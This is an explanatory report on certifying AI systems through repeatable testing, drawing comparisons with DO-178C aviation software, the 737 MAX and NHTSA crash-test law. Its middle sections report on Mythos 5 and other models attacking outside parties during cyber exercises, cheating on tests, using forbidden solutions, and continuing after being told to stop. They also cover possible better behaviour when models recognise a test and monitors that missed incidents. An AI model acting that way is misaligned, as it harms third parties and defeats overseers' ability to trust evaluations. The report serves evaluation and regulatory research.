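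The share of requests whose verdicts change is hard to interpret without knowing how many times each request was run. A request that gets a bad answer 1% of the time will show a change in about 5% of sets of five runs and 18% of sets of 20. A regulator who wanted to limit such changes would also have to specify the number of runs.

Larsen also measured how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of five. For Llama, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority is a lenient standard for safety, though, since a request that gets three refusals and two harmful answers would count as refused, yet someone who keeps asking will get a harmful answer. In the 454 combinations of model and request where a model complied at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get it to comply was about two.

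Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they give the most stable verdicts. However, the most stable setting did not produce the fewest harmful answers. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that answers at this setting were sometimes too incoherent to help anyone.

### The same request in other words

Levy and Perl support their certification scheme with the claim that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor changes in wording. Their source is *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl also worked on, but that experiment measured something else.

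Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a published safety test and gave each to 11 open models in 20 different wordings. An automatic judge scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0 for compliance and 0.5 for something in between. They averaged these scores over the requests to give each model 20 safety scores, one per wording. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was at least five percentage points for most models, and the largest gap, for Mixtral 8x7B, was 20 points.

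The gap between the average scores of the best and worst wordings is the minimum share of requests whose verdicts differ between them. The actual share can be higher. If one wording gets harmful answers to 16 of the 160 requests and another gets harmful answers to a different 16, both score 90% and the gap is zero, but 32 verdicts differ. The share could be much smaller between two ordinary wordings. The models tested were all open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, not the leading models.

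If the models sampled at random, the 20 scores would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect. To check for this, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pairs of wordings. For the median model, 11 of 45 pairs differed significantly, compared with about two expected by chance. So wording does affect these models, and small changes can be enough. Qwen2-7B outlined how to smuggle cocaine when the request followed one polite introduction and the word "TASK" in capitals, but refused when the introduction was slightly different and "task" was in lower case.

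All 20 versions contained the same request, and only the text and punctuation around it changed. The experiment did not cover much larger changes in wording, such as a patient writing "My back is killing me" instead of asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril in a clear sentence.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. They would instead require human oversight for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and warnings to users for other uses. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, that a score from one wording is not enough. A failure rate measured over randomly drawn wordings already includes the effect of wording.

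### Succeeding every time

A user who relies on a system every day needs it to work every time. Researchers therefore distinguish two scores for repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, from November 2026, is one of several papers to define them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a system succeeds at a task with probability s and the attempts are independent,

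pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers calculate both for each task and then average over the tasks. Suppose one system has an even chance of success at every task, while another always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts, but the first has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both. The second would be far easier to certify, because an assessor could restrict the certificate to the tasks at which it succeeds.

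*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter standard to questions that most people find easy. One task is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam, from Google DeepMind, has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when any success in several tries counted, so they could answer questions from every family, but not reliably.

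Part of this drop is arithmetic. A system that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Small error rates compound when someone needs several right answers, so the lower score is not necessarily evidence of a further defect in the models.

Each original question in the exam had to draw at least one wrong answer from a panel of five models with four tries each, so the exam does not measure how often these models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions and miscounted objects among the main mistakes. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual problems than with text. A chatbot that only reads and writes might therefore do better.

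Repeated runs matter even more for *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by operating software, because an early mistake can change the steps that follow. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model that attempted 87 tasks five times each. The agent succeeded in 19.3% of individual runs. It completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could not have distinguished those 12 from the others. Average scores did not show this variation either, because they hardly changed between repeats while individual tasks switched between success and failure.

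The measured variation also differed between rounds. The agent's results varied on 25% of the full set of 87 tasks. In a separate round with the same configuration, it attempted 50 of those tasks again, and its results varied on 23 of them (46%). If the 50 had been typical of the full set, results would have varied on about 13.

Newer agents can be very steady on one kind of task and poor on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in which they must decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop, and gives them three attempts at each task. On tasks where stopping was right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on every task it got right at least once. On tasks where diverting was right, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which all three attempts were right, and the best agent got all three right on 11% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" tasks than on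 "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, was steadier on "go" tasks. A single reliability score would hide these differences, so a certificate would have to name the kinds of task it covers.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which is based on ten runs of each of 500 tasks, criticises the common practice of reporting a success rate from a single run. A rule could easily correct this by requiring makers to state how many runs each score is based on and to publish the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

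Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate s, they calculate (2s − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that deletes the wrong database in every run is perfectly consistent by this measure. They therefore report safety separately and leave it out of their overall average, so that good behaviour in most runs cannot offset a rare catastrophe. They also compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. Two runs may reach the same result through different steps, which makes it harder for an auditor to check whether the agent followed the rules.

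### From one version to the next

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability, which they define as a mix of consistency, robustness to small disturbances and well-judged confidence, improved only a little. This was true of all the major developers. A regulator therefore can't assume a more capable version will be more repeatable.

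Larsen's results cover two successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer model, Qwen 3 8B, refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and the older one, Qwen 2.5 7B, refused 81.3%, so the newer model was clearly safer by average score. However, labels changed between runs for 27.7% of requests with the newer model and 26.3% with the older one. The models differ slightly in size, so this is not a clean test of an update, but it does show that the average can improve without any gain in repeatability.

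To learn what an update has changed, an assessor has to run the same tasks before and after it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method, though it uses the method to compare settings. A task counts as reliable if the agent succeeds in every run. The assessor counts the tasks that were reliable only before the update and those that are reliable only after it, then uses a standard test (McNemar's) to check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would produce. Suppose a new version gains 30 reliable tasks out of 500 and loses 20. The share of reliable tasks rises by two percentage points, but the product is now worse for customers who depended on the 20 tasks it lost.

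None of these experiments tested a commercial service before and after an unannounced update, which is the case that matters most for a certificate. An assessor who had kept her questions and the old answers could ask the questions again and compare the answers. With ordinary sampling, she would need many repeats to distinguish the effect of the update from chance. If the service were exactly repeatable, a single run would be enough, because any difference would have to come from a change in the system.

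### What exact repeatability leaves open

That is a good reason for a regulator to ask for a repeatable mode, at least for testing. If the chatbot's logs recorded the exact text, settings and version, investigators could also use this mode to replay the conversation that preceded an injury, then remove one instruction at a time to see which mattered. For uses where a wrong answer can put someone in hospital, answers that take 60% longer may be acceptable.

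But the fix doesn't help with other wordings or new questions, so an assessor would still need just as large a sample. Having the system estimate its own chance of success can partly address untested questions. Rabanser and colleagues have each agent state its confidence, then compare that with the result. If an agent states 80% confidence on 100 tasks, it should succeed on about 80 of them. They summarise the match with a Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent with a good score could refer doubtful cases to a person. However, researchers can check the match only on tasks they have already run, and it may not hold for unfamiliar tasks, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

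Stanovsky and colleagues compare this with crash tests. Engineers who have seen a car withstand a crash at 100 kilometres an hour expect it to withstand one at 60, because they know how speed, mass and construction determine the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so an assessor who has seen a thousand perfectly repeatable answers about pairs of drugs has no such reason to expect a sound answer about three drugs.

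## Evaluation experiments: whether passing a test predicts behaviour in use

A crash rating is useful to a car buyer because another laboratory would give much the same rating, and because cars on the road behave like the one tested. Likewise, a certificate based on an AI system's test score is useful only if laboratories running the same test agree and the system behaves after release as it did under test.

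### Agreement between laboratories

Government AI safety institutes have studied the first of these by running the same tests on the same models and comparing results. Their international network had held three of these exercises by the summer of 2025. The third gave agents tasks involving private data, fraud and cybersecurity, and the institutes focused on testing methods rather than on how well the models did. Scores can depend on details that test descriptions often omit, such as the model's temperature setting, how many attempts and steps an agent gets, and whether a person or another model does the marking.

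Two sets of measurements show how much the design of a test can matter. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, separately measured how often an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise attacks outsiders unconnected to it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one simulated exercise, and that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In October, AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

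Anthropic's test recreated a single incident, while AISI's used 100 different scenarios. Mythos 5 did worst of the three on both, but a regulator with a pass mark of 5% would have rejected Opus 5 on one test and approved it on the other.

AISI's figures depend on choices that could easily have been different. The institute tracked each run through five stages of misconduct, but these rates include only the runs that reached the last stage. An older model, Opus 4.8, got that far in 8% of its runs, but in 27% it reached an earlier stage that was already outside the limits of the exercise. It might have gone further with more working memory, which it filled in 153 of its 200 runs before using all its turns. AISI also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to simulate the outside world and classify what every model did. A different judge might produce different rates, as Larsen found when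 a second judge marked the same answers.

A standard could settle all these choices in advance. Publishing the entire test is the surest way to make laboratories agree, but its questions and answers can then end up in the text on which developers train their next models, a problem called *contamination*. If a model would get 80% of fresh questions right, but 30% of the test has leaked and it answers all of those questions correctly from memory, it scores 86%. Two laboratories would agree on that score, even though it overstates how well the model will do on new questions.

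Hassabis proposes keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. This prevents models from scoring well by memorising answers, provided that the maker does not keep a copy of the questions when the assessor sends them to the maker's servers. However, outsiders can then no longer check whether the questions are fair. Secrecy also does not stop a model from cheating during the test. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in some runs of its cybersecurity tests. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

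### When a model recognises the test

A secret question may still look like a test question. The health chatbot might give its kidney warning when a tidy paragraph introduces "a 62-year-old woman taking lisinopril", but omit it when someone types "back killing me, can i take ibuprofen". *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is what matters to a certifier.

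The effect could be large. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs and always behaves well in those, while in the others it fails at the same rate m as it would in use. Its failure rate on the test is then (1 − a) × m, which means that

m = test failure rate / (1 − a).

A model that fails in 1% of test runs has a failure rate in use of 1% if it never recognises the test, but 20% if it recognises 95% of the runs and never fails in those. More testing would make the 1% more precise but wouldn't distinguish these cases. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. By the 3/p rule, 300 independent runs without a failure support an upper limit of 1%. If the model recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 provide any evidence, and the limit rises to about 10%.

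Anthropic publishes figures on how often awareness of being tested shapes a model's choices. During an audit, its investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how far this awareness shaped what the model did. It shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic reports how common this is but gives little idea of how it changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

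If awareness prevented every failure that would otherwise have occurred in that 43% of transcripts, the failure rate in use would be about 1.75 times the measured rate, which is not disastrous. But this calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous scenarios as tests no more often than harmless ones. Scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible may well be the easiest to recognise, in which case the average is a poor guide to the failures a regulator most wants to prevent.

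One response is to make tests more realistic, ideally by building them from records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real ones. In another UK AISI evaluation, which covered Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, all the models could tell the difference when asked. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried on its own initiative to sabotage safety research, but AISI did not regard this as conclusive, since recognising the test might have changed how the models behaved.

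Real records also have limits. An assessor needs permission to read other people's conversations, and those conversations show how people used the previous version. If the model does something that isn't in the record, someone has to invent the response it would have received, and the model may detect this. In AISI's 100 scenarios, a simulator made up the results of the agents' commands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that the results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

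Such suspicions could bias a score in either direction, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. A model that takes its surroundings for a harmless simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it suspects someone is checking its conduct.

Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Real tasks far outnumber tests, so even a low rate produces many false suspicions. If a company's agents handle 1,000 real tasks for every test, at that rate they will wrongly suspect a simulation seven or eight times for each test they could correctly identify. An investigator therefore learns little about whether an agent was in a simulation from a log showing that it thought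 so. AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

### The Mythos 5 replays

The most detailed study of these problems began with a series of cybersecurity exercises that UK AISI gave seven models in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

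The rate depended on the task. Some exercises had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the forbidden solution in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. A certificate for an agent would need to state whether its operational domain includes tasks that nobody can complete within the rules, since employers presumably set such tasks by accident quite often.

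AISI then replayed the worst run from just before a key action. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 statements suggesting or making clear that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They tested nine levels of clarification, letting the model continue 25 times at each level with simulated responses. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 carried on in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still carried on in three runs out of 25.

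They also asked models directly whether continuing would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often continued in circumstances where they answered that it would. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models. Still, a written test of what an agent should do seems a poor guide to what it will do many steps into a difficult task.

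The 100 scenarios tested whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted the final stage, and the main reason for not attempting it that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
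| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score but should not get the same certificate. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might fail in an easier setting, and a more skilled later version might fail too. Opus 5.5's written reasoning suggests that it mostly held back for the right reasons. But its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario tend to give the same result, the runs support an upper limit on its failure rate no lower than about 3%.

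According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in the newer Claude models, while AISI cannot rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. There is some evidence for both explanations. In its September study of other incidents, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, a fault it considers central to Mythos 5's conduct. It measured this with a test it had kept out of training. AISI found that the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

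Neither finding is conclusive. Anthropic's measure is itself a test, which a newer model might recognise. AISI's finding is a correlation between two things that both changed from one model to the next. Separating them would take an experiment that changes a model's awareness of the test without changing its training. For example, researchers could remove the clues that give the test away and see whether misconduct returns. Until someone does this convincingly, a regulator could reasonably refuse a certificate because of a 60% result, but could not reasonably grant one on a 0% result alone.

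### Checks that gave no warning

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 failed more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8's tendency to run out of room may exaggerate the difference. Anthropic had identified this kind of fault, reporting that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but had not found how serious it could become.

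In September, Anthropic wrote about four incidents, separate from AISI's test, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us" about the severity of the problem, it said. Anthropic attributes this mostly to a gap in its tests, not to evaluation awareness. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain. Even a model that never recognised a test could therefore pass all of them and still fail in a situation that the tests did not cover.

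OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had passed the company's standard checks, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favourable results from the checks and the trial.

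Flattery is hard to catch by marking answers one at a time, because any single compliment may be deserved. Suppose the old version praises 60% of users' business plans and the new one praises 70%. An assessor who gave both versions the same 1,000 plans would see a difference more than four times as large as chance would normally produce. This test takes little effort, but the assessor has to decide beforehand to count praise, and has to compare the new version with the previous one rather than with a fixed pass mark. OpenAI's failure was noticed quickly because users posted the most absurd examples online. A smaller shift that produced no absurd examples might have lasted for months.

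### Volkswagen and checks after release

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that the company had fitted the cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the movements of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Repeating the official test in a second laboratory would have confirmed the clean result. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road.

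The comparison between Volkswagen and language models fails in several ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting code on purpose, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code to find. A law that bans only deliberate cheating would not cover this. Volkswagen's software also made the cars cleaner whenever it detected the test, whereas a model may behave worse when it detects signs of a simulation. An exhaust reading also needs much less interpretation than a chatbot's answer.

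The remedy does carry over to AI systems, since an assessor can examine them in use too. Random spot checks can find harms that nobody noticed, which a rule that makers report incidents would miss. If an assessor reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. Spot checks work well for failures like a missing kidney warning but badly for rare disasters. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, it found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as serious. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had about one chance in 7,000 of including any of the seven runs.

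Finding events this rare requires automatic monitors that read everything, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the surroundings as simulated and the actions as harmless. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. A certificate for the model alone would ignore these safeguards, while a certificate for the whole product would have to lapse if the maker switched them off, as both organisations had done for their tests.

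The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes keeping pre-release testing but shifting the emphasis to gradual release, live monitoring and authorisation that the maker has to renew. Regular renewal would let assessors repeatedly compare test results with behaviour in use. Assessors would also need access that the maker cannot withdraw. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its latest model out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

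## Aircraft and vehicles: the record of approval by repeatable tests

No airline may fly a new airliner until an aviation authority has approved it, so the manufacturer cannot withhold it from assessors. The authority examines the software as well as the aircraft itself. It checks how the engineers built the software and how thoroughly they tested it, because no fleet could fly enough hours to prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

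### How engineers certify aircraft software

The usual route is DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which sets how much checking it needs.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
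|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No set share of the code |
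| E | None | Nothing, because the standard does not apply |

A maker has to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, but meeting them does not justify claiming a particular failure rate.

Many of the objectives concern tracing the links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose an alarm must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet, its wheels are up and its engines are near idle. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each and derive tests from the requirements. An inspector can then start from any requirement and find its code and tests, or start from any line of code and check which requirement it serves. If a line serves none, the maker must remove or justify it.

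Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests have run, called *structural coverage*. At level B, two tests of the alarm could be enough, one in which it sounds and one in which it stays silent. Level A requires at least four, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. If a programmer had forgotten to check the wheels, the alarm would sound in the test with the wheels down, and the engineers would find the mistake.

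This approval process relies on repeatability, since a test on the ground is evidence about a flight only if the same inputs produce the same output. Crashes caused by code that departed from its requirements are extremely rare, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to DO-178C and how much to backup systems, cautious design and trained pilots.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software can meet its requirements every time and still cause fatal crashes. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a program that Boeing had added to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply. MCAS measured the angle with only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to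 raise it. MCAS was doing what its requirements specified, and would have done the same in any other 737 MAX with the same false reading.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds, so it classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the nose drop, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had several apparent problems to deal with at once.

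Repeating the simulator test a thousand times would not have exposed this, because every run left out the same alarms. A certifier of the health chatbot would make a similar mistake by assuming that everyone who reads "check with your pharmacist" will do it.

Repeatability did help after the crashes, because engineers could reproduce the behaviour from recorded data and test a correction, which Boeing could then install in every aircraft. The revised program compares the readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

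### Neural networks in the cockpit

Tracing fails for a neural network even if the network is perfectly repeatable. The code of a network that finds the runway in a camera image is a short series of multiplications and additions, which engineers can trace in the normal way. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of *weights*, numbers that training adjusts together to reduce errors over a whole collection of images. No particular group of weights corresponds to the requirement to recognise a runway in rain, so an inspector cannot trace a single weight back to a requirement.

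Structural coverage also loses its value for a neural network. Almost any image runs every line of the code, so one test can reach full statement coverage while showing nothing about how the network will handle other images.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system, and that nobody can separate this behaviour from the data and training behind it. Its answer is to trace requirements to data as well as code. The maker declares an operational domain and shows that its images represent that domain. If five measurements describe a landing approach (say distance, height, sideways offset, time of day and visibility) and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations. Ten images of each would make a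 million, which is feasible because engineers can generate many of them by computer.

The maker tests the network on images not used in training and on slightly altered ones. EASA's 2024 guidance assumes that the maker freezes the weights before approval, so that the aircraft flies with the same network that passed the tests.

A draft joint standard from EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE International, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would put much of this into practice. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor for running neural networks, says the draft divides the work into two stages. Engineers first design and validate the model. They then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, following DO-178C and the equivalent standard for electronics as far as possible. The second check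 matters because the aircraft's chip may add numbers in a different order from the computer used for training, which can change the rounding.

Engineers can also place conventional software around the learned part. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) concerns a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Suppose the helicopter weighs four tonnes empty and seven at most. A simple monitor, developed under DO-178C, could reject any estimate outside that range and tell the crew to use their own calculation. The maker could then argue for a lower level for the network, since its wildest errors would never reach the crew. But the monitor would accept an estimate of 5.5 tonnes when the true weight was 6.3, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the monitor's rule catches errors. Work in this area has often started with less critical uses.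 *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites precedents that include two papers on low-criticality systems and a network, designed for level C, that reads runway signs.

Most of this was still in draft in late 2026. EASA published detailed specifications in November 2025 and still called them a proposal in September 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover AI that assists or works with people and leave generative systems, such as language models, for a later extension. In June 2026 EASA also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and on operations with no human present.

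The committee behind the joint standard had aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In August the helicopter paper still cited the 2025 consultation draft. EUROCAE planned a companion report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

### What American law means by an objective test

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the vehicles afterwards and seek penalties if they fail, so a maker needs to know that its test will give the same result as the government's. The Safety Act of 1966 requires every standard to be "stated in objective terms".

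In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the United States Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided what counts as an objective test. NHTSA had issued a standard that in effect required airbags. To comply, a car had to keep the forces on a crash-test dummy below set limits. The carmakers objected that two dummies could both meet the official specification and still give different readings. For example, one could have a stiffer neck than the other, which changed the forces on the head. The court agreed. It held that an objective test must be able to give identical results "when test conditions are exactly duplicated", and that the result must be based on instrument readings rather than opinions.

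NHTSA had promised to disregard a failure in its own tests if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused it. The court called this assurance illusory because officials would have to judge the cause case by case. The agency could require carmakers to invent new safety devices, but not the instrument for measuring them. The court struck down only the dummy specification and postponed the airbag deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA had issued a better specification.

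Carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human body. The court saw no need to decide that, so a test can be objective in the court's sense and still predict injuries badly.

### An objective test for a learned driver

The ruling matters again because NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. These should become federal standards, so both the requirements and the tests must be objective, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies (Bloomberg News, *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). The push followed a series of mishaps in which robotaxis from Waymo, the leading American operator, drove through construction zones at speed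 and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

Suppose a standard required a car to stop for a school bus. If the maker has frozen the weights and made the calculations repeatable, the same recorded images will produce the same braking every time. A test in simulation could then literally satisfy the 1972 definition. On a track, nobody can duplicate the conditions exactly, because the sun moves and camera noise varies slightly. These differences may change the result when the car barely detects the bus.

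NHTSA could instead judge the car over many runs, say 300, and allow up to five failures. A car that fails 0.5% of the time would pass this test 99.6% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would pass only 0.2% of the time. Two laboratories would nearly always agree about either car, but they would disagree in about half of cases about a car that fails 2% of the time. A maker could still be almost certain of passing by building a car with a failure rate well below the limit. It is unclear whether a court would count results from such a test as "identical results", but the test would serve the purpose the judges gave for the rule, which was to let makers rely on their own tests.

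The ruling also creates a risk of contamination. The agency has to publish the test conditions to make them reproducible, and a maker can then train its system on that exact bus at that exact distance. The agency could instead publish the procedure for creating scenes, with ranges for the distance, the light and the position of the bus, and draw the actual scenes at random on the day of the test. The procedure and the pass mark would still be objective, even though nobody would know the scenes in advance.

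A fixed standard is also hard to apply to software that changes. NHTSA has run into this problem with exemptions, which let companies sell vehicles that do not meet every existing standard. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, but found this often impractical for automated vehicles. Since June 2025, it has attached to such exemptions a permanent duty of oversight and an "operational authorization" that it can revise. A company might start with slow driving in one district and later get permission for more. NHTSA thus reviews what the vehicle can do now, without having to predict what it may do after future updates.

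### The United Nations rules on automated driving

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations relied much less on fixed tests in the automated driving rules it adopted in June 2026. In March, Japan's representative had explained that the drafts depended more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

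Each kind of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others. A maker can simulate thousands of versions of a scene, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a bus. But a simulated child may not look like a real one to the car's cameras, so the maker must also show that its simulation is credible. Track tests put the real car, with its real brakes and sensors, through fewer scenes and can expose errors in the simulation. Trials on public roads add situations that nobody thought to stage.

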